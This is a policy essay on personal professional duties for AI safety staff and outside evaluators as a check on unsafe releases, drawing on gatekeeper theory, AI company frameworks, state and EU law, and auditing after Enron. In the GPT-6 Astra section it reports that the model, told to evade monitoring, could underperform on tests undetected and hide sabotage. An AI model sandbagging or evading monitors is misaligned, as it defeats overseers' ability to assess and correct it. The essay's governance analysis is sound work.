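# Professional duties for AI safety staff and evaluators as a check on unsafe releases

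## What a gatekeeper is and when a personal duty could deter

Professional duties for AI safety staff would bind the individuals who test AI systems, in addition to any legal duties on the companies that build them. Such a duty might require an engineer to report a danger to senior management and keep raising it until someone responds, or to tell a regulator. An engineer who broke it might be fined or lose a licence to practise. The aim is to make it harder for developers to release unsafe models. "Release" here includes making a model available within the company as well as to the public.

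No country has a regime of this kind for AI, so most of the evidence comes from occupations where lawmakers have tried something similar, including company auditors, corporate lawyers, credit raters, licensed engineers, aircraft certifiers, therapists, bank compliance officers and factory inspectors. In AI, the relevant people are mostly safety staff, a developer's employees who assess or reduce the dangers of its models, and outside evaluators, non-employees who test the models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. AI auditors, who do related work, are outside bodies that check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard.

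Legal scholars usually analyse such duties using the idea of a gatekeeper, a person or firm that can block harmful conduct by withholding an approval or service the wrongdoer needs.

### Kraakman's theory

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but who might be able to prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the obvious case. Kraakman also had in mind proposals to penalise employers for hiring illegal immigrants.

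A company that wants to sell shares on the strength of false accounts needs an auditor's signature. Its managers may stand to make a fortune, so a fine may not deter them, but the auditor earns only a fee from the deal. *Beyond Liability*, by the law professor Lawrence Cunningham (2007), quotes Kraakman's 1984 description of such outsiders as having "less to gain and more to lose" than inside managers. A penalty too weak to deter the managers can therefore still deter the auditor, and without the signature the sale does not happen.

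Punishing the company more harshly is often better than penalizing individuals. Kraakman's later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), describes personal liability mainly as a supplement for cases where liability on the firm is inadequate, for instance because the firm could not pay for the harm it caused. Managers of a company near bankruptcy may also have little to fear from a penalty on the company. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that penalties on gatekeepers make sense only if adding them deters wrongdoing more cheaply than relying on penalties for the company and the culprits. He thinks this is difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove to policymakers who are already wary of new liability.

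Kraakman proposed four conditions for judging whether forced gatekeeping is worthwhile, which the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces. In plain words:

- The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the authorities could practicably impose on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- Private gatekeepers, left to themselves, have too little reason to prevent it.
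- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties. A lawyer who fears liability for clients' frauds will be more suspicious of honest clients too.

These conditions are the standard for every occupation examined later, and reliable prevention is probably the hardest to meet. Kraakman wrote in the 1998 survey that success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around an honest gatekeeper. If one auditor refuses, the company may find another. Cunningham makes the more basic point that there has to be a gate, with no other way through. An outside evaluator whose approval is optional fails this test, since the developer can release the model without it.

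Detection can be nearly as big a problem, because a duty to investigate does little good when looking harder would not have helped. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, the law professor Frank Partnoy mentions Aurora Foods, where managers allegedly disabled accounting software and kept a second set of books to fool the auditors. Partnoy thinks any gatekeeper would have found that fraud very costly to uncover.

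### Reputational capital and how it fails

A duty would be unnecessary if gatekeepers already had good enough reasons to turn away bad clients. The standard argument that they do is that approving one bad client puts at risk their reputational capital, the standing they have built up over many clients. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* describes auditors, lawyers and securities analysts as people who "pledge their reputational capital to vouch for information". Enron was the American energy company whose collapse in an accounting scandal in 2001 made gatekeeper failure a public issue.

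The argument is strongest when no single client supplies much of the gatekeeper's revenue. In a 2002 interview with Multinational Monitor, Coffee said that an auditor once had to be irrational to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than one percent of its revenue. By 2002, he said, auditors had come to use the audit to reach senior managers, to whom they could sell consulting and software advice. One client could then bring in so much money that losing it would hurt the firm more than damage to its reputation.

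Partnoy doubts the argument even when the gatekeeper has no dominant client. Suppose a gatekeeper certifies that securities worth 25 dollars are worth 50. It can earn fees or future business now, while its reputation suffers only later, and only if investors realise what happened. A rational gatekeeper will weigh the gain against the possible loss. Partnoy also finds it odd that so many scholars doubt that reputation keeps companies honest when they sell securities, yet trust it to keep gatekeepers honest.

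In a review of the theory in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), the law professor Katja Langenbucher points out that for many kinds of gatekeeper, the market cannot reliably observe a failure afterwards. An evaluator who overlooks a dangerous ability in an AI model suffers no loss of reputation if nobody uses that ability, or if nobody can trace the resulting harm to the model. The market might therefore be unable to tell careless evaluators from careful ones for years.

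A firm's incentives can also differ from those of the people in it. An audit firm may have thousands of clients, but the career of the partner in charge of a big account may depend on that one client. Langenbucher notes that it can be rational for such a partner to build a reputation for being accommodating, especially when there is little future business left to protect. Kraakman thought a firm's size gave some protection, because partners in a large firm share income and liability and so have reason to restrain each other.

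A profession also has a collective reputation, which any member can exploit without contributing to it. Professional associations try to protect that reputation with codes of conduct and licences they can revoke, but Cunningham judges that they have not been particularly good at this policing. It is also unclear which reputation a gatekeeper wants. Investors might prefer an auditor known for toughness, but managers have often hired the auditor, and scholars disagree about whether corporate lawyers seek investors' trust or managers' goodwill.

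### Duties that are easy to run together

Suppose a safety engineer finds a week before release that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards. The engineer's duty depends on which obligation applies.

A duty of care requires the engineer to test competently and record the result accurately, which the engineer can do even if managers ignore the finding. A duty to escalate goes further by requiring the engineer to take the concern to higher levels of the company until somebody answers it. American securities lawyers have had roughly this duty since the reforms that followed Enron. Cunningham observes that it lacks the gatekeeper's usual remedy, because it does not require the lawyer to withhold help that the client needs.

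A duty to report to a regulator or another outsider is a whistleblowing duty, which differs from gatekeeping. A gatekeeper can refuse a client or resign and keep the reason confidential, while someone with only a reporting duty can file the report and carry on with the work. Refusing sign-off is the act that fits Kraakman's model, but it can block a release only where the product may not be released without a named person's approval.

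Personal liability attaches a consequence to breaking any of these duties. The engineer might owe a fine to a regulator, owe damages to victims, or lose a licence. A company can write a duty to escalate into its handbook without making the engineer personally liable for breaking it.

Duties to report and to investigate can undermine each other. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would report suspicions about clients to a regulator and receive immunity in return. He imagines that an underwriter, the bank that brings a company's shares to market, suspects fraud and reports it. If the immunity is narrow, reporting may leave the bank worse off, because the report shows that it saw warning signs and a court may therefore expect a more thorough investigation. If the immunity is broad, the bank has little reason to keep investigating after it reports.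 An AI evaluator with a similar reporting duty could face the same problem. Tuch still supports the proposal, partly because a low threshold for reporting makes it harder for gatekeepers to benefit from ignoring signs of wrongdoing.

The standard of liability also affects the engineer's incentives. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm even if they were careful. Negligence is failing to take the care a competent person would have taken, and recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. If only recklessness is penalized, an engineer can largely avoid penalties by not running a test that might reveal such a risk, whereas under a negligence rule, skipping that test may itself be a breach.

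Scholars dispute whether gatekeeping firms should face strict liability, a question best discussed under credit rating agencies. The case for negligence is stronger for employees. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose work Kraakman summarises, argue that firms should be strictly liable for the harm they cause, while their employees should be liable only for negligence. Part of their reasoning is that employees have limited assets. An employee with 200,000 dollars in savings can lose no more than that, however great the harm. Taking care makes that loss only somewhat less likely under strict liability but removes the liability altogether under negligence, so a negligence rule gives the employee a stronger reason to take care.

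Strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for misconduct, an effect identified by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. Looking helps the firm prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that makes the firm more likely to be held to account. An AI developer could be tempted to run fewer internal safety tests for the same reason, and an engineer's duty to escalate does little if nobody commissions the test that would trigger it.

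### Employees and outside evaluators

Kraakman's ideal gatekeeper has assets and a career apart from the company it checks, but a safety employee usually has neither. The developer pays the employee's salary, may have granted them shares that rise in value with a successful release, and will write their job reference. Scholars have still stretched the term to cover insiders who can block a transaction, such as compliance officers. Langenbucher remarks that this shifts the argument from third-party enforcement towards ordinary corporate governance. An employee does have the advantage that, after months of work on a model, they will probably see things that an outsider would not.

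An employer can also undo a personal penalty by paying it, so that a fine meant for an employee falls on the developer instead. According to Kraakman, well-capitalised firms invariably shield their managers through insurance or by promising to cover their losses, unless the law forbids it.

An outside evaluator may have other clients, and so more freedom to say no. But it may see only what the developer chooses to show, and the developer can decide not to hire it again. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to catch wrongdoers, and the same is true of outside evaluators. Hiring an outsider may also protect the client more than the public. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira discuss companies that enforcers treat leniently because they relied on outside compliance experts. They want this leniency to depend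 on the experts facing a meaningful threat of liability, or at least on some transparency about the experts' work.

### An engineer decides whether to speak

The following numbers are invented. The engineer who found the broken safeguards can escalate or stay silent. Silence risks a sanction of 500,000 dollars. Speaking carries a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost 2 million dollars in lost pay and prospects, which makes an expected loss of 400,000 dollars. If *p* is the probability that the authorities punish silence, the sanction tips the choice only when

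*p* × 500,000 > 0.20 × 2,000,000

or when *p* is above 0.8. The authorities would have to punish silence at least 80% of the time before the sanction alone could make speaking the better bet.

That is a very high rate. Before any punishment, the danger has to come to light, investigators have to establish what the engineer knew, and a regulator or court has to act. If each step has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, *p* is 12.5% and the expected sanction is 62,500 dollars. The fine would have to rise to 3.2 million dollars to compensate for the low chance of punishment, and most engineers could not pay it. In this situation, Polinsky and Shavell favour criminal penalties for employees. The engineer could also lose a licence, and if it is worth 2 million dollars to them, the required rate of punishment falls to 20%. An inspector who reads internal test records could also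 raise *p* by catching an engineer's silence before it leads to harm.

Indemnity weakens deterrence. If the employer covers 80% of the $500,000 fine, the engineer pays $100,000, and even if punishment were certain, it would not outweigh the risk of speaking up.

Protection from retaliation can have the same effect as a much larger fine. If it cuts the chance of retaliation from 20% to 5%, the expected loss from speaking drops to 100,000 dollars and the required rate of punishment for silence drops to 20%, the same as if the fine had risen to 2 million dollars. Protection that only compensates people afterwards is weaker. If an engineer could count on recovering half of the 2 million dollars lost to retaliation, the required rate would still be 40%.

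The calculation should also include conscience. An engineer who would give up 150,000 dollars to avoid having kept quiet would speak up if the rate of punishment were only 50%. One who would give up more than 400,000 dollars would speak up without any law. At the more realistic 12.5% rate, the sanction changes the behaviour only of engineers whose conscience is worth between 337,500 and 400,000 dollars to them, which may be very few people. A professional duty might do more by making engineers value speaking up more, if they come to regard it as part of the job, or by making managers resent it less, because the engineer had no choice.

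Once engineers can raise concerns easily and face personal risk if they stay silent, they have reason to escalate trivial worries too, and managers may stop reading them. In his survey, Kraakman reports a similar concern about managers who overcomply to reduce their personal risk. Escalating even a grave and well-founded concern also leaves the decision with the managers who receive it, and they can still release the model unless the engineer can refuse a sign-off that the release requires.

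## AI safety staff and outside evaluators in 2026: what they may do and must do

Safety staff at the leading AI developers test models and advise on their release, but senior executives make the decision. Outside evaluators usually have even less say. The duties in American and European AI law fall almost entirely on companies, and a safety engineer who keeps quiet about a danger does not break them.

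### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy on severe risks, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. At the higher "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI's own tests of an upcoming model, Astra, showed such large advances in coding and hacking that the company could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. It took these steps after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another organisation's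 systems.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described how the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and now judged those protections sufficient. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

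After the test results are in, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, advises the company's leadership before the decision. OpenAI says the group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend anything from approval to further testing or stronger protections. Leadership then accepts or rejects the advice. OpenAI did not disclose in *Path to Astra* what the group recommended or whether anyone dissented.

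Some tests block a model automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before wider internal use, and it paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. Outsiders rarely see internal releases, and OpenAI chooses the tests and the pass mark and can change both.

The company also released Astra with known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI justified the release by saying that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra was otherwise less likely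 to violate safety restrictions. A competent engineer could have weighed that evidence differently, but the framework does not let such an engineer veto a release.

It may also have become harder to identify the person responsible for a test result. Alex Goryachev cites a Financial Times report of 17 August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and divided the evaluation work among senior staff in other groups. If this second-hand account is right, a law requiring the head of testing to sign off on a release would first have to specify who that is.

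Staff without a veto can still influence releases. In late September, OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that internal warnings can delay a model, but the same warning might have had less effect at a less favourable time. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown.

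The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up as an independent oversight body in 2024, sits above the executives. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it has authority to delay a launch. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board the committee belongs to, says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI. The committee is probably the strongest check in the company's formal structure, but it relies on company leaders' briefings. If managers leave out an engineer's concern, it may never reach the people who could act on it. A duty to escalate is supposed to solve this problem.

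### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one employee below the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal part in decisions about developing and releasing models. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report, on which colleagues comment. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

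The officer's listed duties include approving release decisions, which is close to a personal sign-off. The strength of this power is unclear because the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not give the officer a fixed term or special protection from dismissal.

The board learns of the decision afterwards, and so does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Both must approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

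Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with each model. When it releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it also publishes an analysis of that model's risks. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater than any it has already analysed. Employees could be working with the model throughout that period.

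Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that pausing while others continue could let the least careful developers set the pace, so it will not commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

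The rewrite probably made it harder for employees to object. An engineer could once point to a missing safeguard and a promise to pause. The main requirement now is that two executives weigh risks and benefits, so an engineer who thinks they did this badly may have no breach to report. Anthropic was already relying less on measurement and more on judgement under the old rules. In February, it said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. A personal duty would face the same difficulty, because a court would have to decide what a competent engineer should have concluded from ambiguous tests.

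### What an outside evaluator can do

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about its safety practices. This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets. An evaluator who sees only the public product can easily miss a dangerous ability that the safeguards hide.

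In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the page, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes. The arrangement also weakens the reputational incentive that gatekeeper theory relies on. An evaluator builds a reputation for candour by publishing unwelcome findings, and OpenAI could refuse to let METR publish them.

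Outside testing is also largely optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which developers' internal teams assess a model's abilities and then its safeguards, with third parties helping "where appropriate". Outside testers can still make a model safer before release. For example, OpenAI had external testers look for ways around Astra's safeguards and worked to fix the weaknesses they found. But when the developer decides what to fix, the evaluator is only an adviser and cannot block a release.

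Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers more freedom to publish. They can criticise the Risk Report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire them.

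A full review is mandatory only when a report both covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request one in other cases. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so a damning review might embarrass the company or change its next decision but would not block the current one. Anthropic has said it will try to move the review earlier. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

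### The law puts duties on companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. A developer that meets these requirements does not need the state's permission to release a model.

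The strength of such a law therefore depends on what the companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve developers' frameworks, note that new legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account. However, the law does not necessarily enforce the documents that contain the main release rules, so an executive could break a voluntary release rule without breaking California law. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

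The duty to report incidents also arises late. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases where harm has already occurred, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. One category can apply before harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If an engineer discovers broken safeguards before release, as in the earlier example, the company will usually have no incident to report.

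New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside auditors would then no longer depend on a developer's invitation. An annual audit can find a broken process, but models are released so quickly that it will often come too late to stop a particular one. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by the end of that month OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1.

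Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, including deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act sets no equivalent fine for an engineer who notices a problem and doesn't report it.

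The most recent American commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until those standards exist, it will be hard to say what an auditor must check or what counts as failing.

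### A right to report is not a duty to report

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who tests for hacking ability clearly qualifies, but a colleague who works on making the model faster and happens to find the same danger may not. An independent outside evaluator does not qualify, because the evaluator is not an employee. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a violation of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law.

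A covered employee can report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. In a retaliation case, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

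This is a right to report. The employer may not punish an engineer for using it, and nobody punishes an engineer who stays silent. Under a duty to report, silence would be a breach even if the employer had done nothing to discourage speaking. For the engineer in the earlier example, who is deciding whether to speak, a right reduces the expected harm from retaliation, while a duty adds a possible sanction for silence.

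Turning the right to report into a workable duty would require a clearer trigger as well as a fine. A vague phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" helps an employee who has a right to report, because a good-faith report based on uncertain evidence can still qualify. Under a duty, the same phrase would put the employee at risk, because a regulator could decide after a disaster that the danger had been specific and substantial all along. Anyone unsure would be wise to report everything. A clearer trigger might be a failed test that the developer had identified in advance as a reason not to release.

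Other laws protect a wider group of people. New York's general labour law covers independent contractors as well as employees, and protects disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the activity is legal. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, including reports by contractors and former workers. The EU rules could help an outside evaluator, provided the problem is a breach of the Act and not merely a risky decision.

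Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations and let them seek reinstatement and back pay, but it would not require anyone to report. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Company policies fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that this channel covers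 only breaches of that policy, and that Anthropic had not published the policies that cover other misconduct. AIWI also reads the channel as open to research partners and evaluation organisations, which would give outside evaluators a way to report concerns to the company that SB 53 does not give them.

### What staff have done without a duty

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was much less risky than reporting a particular model, because the signatories disclosed no secrets and signed alongside a thousand colleagues. The letter also took account of Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, since a government could slow every company at once. But because it was about the whole industry, it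 gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

Others resigned, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger may therefore have disagreed less about the long-run danger than about whether to keep working at a company that contributes to it.

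By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. The GPT-6.1 delay supports the second claim, but it does not settle whether Robinson was right about the culture, because a company can delay one model and still discourage people from raising problems with others.

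Resignations like these attract attention partly because someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is more believable than someone who loses nothing by it. Former employees also no longer have to worry about their next promotion. But Coxon and Robinson can no longer see test results for new models or object in the meetings where executives discuss them, and confidentiality agreements may limit what former staff can reveal about older models. The company can also replace them with more accommodating people.

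When an auditor resigns, the client must find another before it can publish audited accounts. OpenAI did not need Robinson's signature to release a model, so Robinson could withhold only labour. That could still matter if enough people with scarce skills left together.

In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that staff who put safety first should quit. The case for this advice is strongest for staff whose warnings managers ignore and whose presence makes a careless company look careful. It is weaker for the researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, because if they had left in August, there might have been nobody to raise those concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell which group is larger, and departures are much more visible than the objections of people who stay.

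Axios reported on 24 November that many current employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported a specific and substantial danger of this kind to the attorney general, but not one who reported it to Axios.

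## Company auditors after Enron

Auditors are close to Kraakman's ideal gatekeeper. A company whose shares trade in the United States must publish yearly accounts with an independent auditor's opinion on them, and an auditor's refusal to give that opinion can ruin the company. Auditors also have legal duties to escalate and report problems, inspectors read their files, and they can lose the right to practise. If such duties change little in auditing, they would probably change even less at an AI developer, where safety staff usually cannot block a release.

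### How Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest audit firms, audited Enron for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner in a central group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of these deals. The partners in charge of the Enron account could overrule him and did. After Enron complained about Bass in early 2001, Andersen took him off Enron work.

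That February, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive and thought its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. A duty to escalate would not obviously have changed this, because Bass had already taken his objections to people who could have refused to sign.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients left, and by the end of August Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

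Andersen's collapse left four very large audit firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their clients make up about 80% of the value of America's listed companies, so destroying another firm would leave many big companies with hardly any choice of auditor. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million and deferred the prosecution. The threat of closure is therefore less believable than it was before, which is one reason to consider penalties for individual auditors.

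### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Before 2002, states licensed American auditors and the profession mostly policed itself. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes the profession's main oversight board as a part-time body that audit firms dominated. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a much stronger board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget, which is funded by fees on companies and audit firms.

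The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. They can therefore catch careless work before a fraud comes to light.

The Act also took the choice of auditor away from managers. A committee of independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, and the Act bars the firm from selling many kinds of consulting to a company it audits. Coates and Srinivasan report that the share of fees companies paid their auditors for services other than auditing fell from almost 51% in 2002 to about 21% in 2005.

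The ban on consulting addressed Coffee's concern that an auditor could earn too much from one client to risk losing it. But Coates and Srinivasan found little evidence in the accounting literature that consulting fees had made accounts less reliable. Those studies mostly measure average effects, so they may miss the effect of fees from a few clients as lucrative as Enron. The ban has also made the question harder to study, since auditors' consulting work now varies much less.

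Section 404 of the Act concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Managers must assess these controls, and at most larger companies the auditor must give an opinion on them. A company may keep weak controls if it discloses them. Congress relied on investors and the fear of lawsuits to make companies fix the weaknesses they had to disclose.

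Other provisions put duties on individuals inside companies. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and section 307 led to rules on when corporate lawyers must report misconduct.

### The duty to report illegal acts

Congress gave auditors a duty to escalate in 1995, six years before Enron collapsed. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one is likely to have occurred. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor must make sure the audit committee knows.

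The auditor must report to the full board if the illegal act materially affects the accounts, managers and directors have not responded adequately, and the auditor expects to have to resign or depart from a standard opinion as a result. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board does not show the auditor that it has done so, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report contains.

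In 2003 the General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit agency was then called, counted just 29 such reports to the SEC since the duty took effect in 1996, or about four a year. By comparison, a Senate report on the Act put the number of restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts, at an average of 150 a year in 1999 and 2000.

Auditors might file few reports because the duty works, since a board that knows its auditor will go to the SEC has a strong reason to fix the problem first. Many restatements also involve honest mistakes. However, the duty was in force throughout the Enron fraud, and its conditions let a reluctant auditor avoid reporting by deciding that an act was probably legal, that its effect was small, or that managers have dealt with it. A duty on AI engineers to report "serious" and "unresolved" dangers would let them avoid reporting in similar ways.

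In 2023 the PCAOB proposed requiring auditors to look more actively for clients' violations of the law. Audit firms objected to the cost and said accountants are not trained to make the legal judgements required. The board did not adopt the proposal, but its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, now includes possible changes to bring its standard on illegal acts into line with section 10A.

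### Who exposed the frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. After screening out frivolous lawsuits, they had 216 cases, and they read the history of each to find who had revealed it.

In the working-paper version, employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. Those with an explicit mandate to look for fraud found only 35% of the frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and just over 50% after it.

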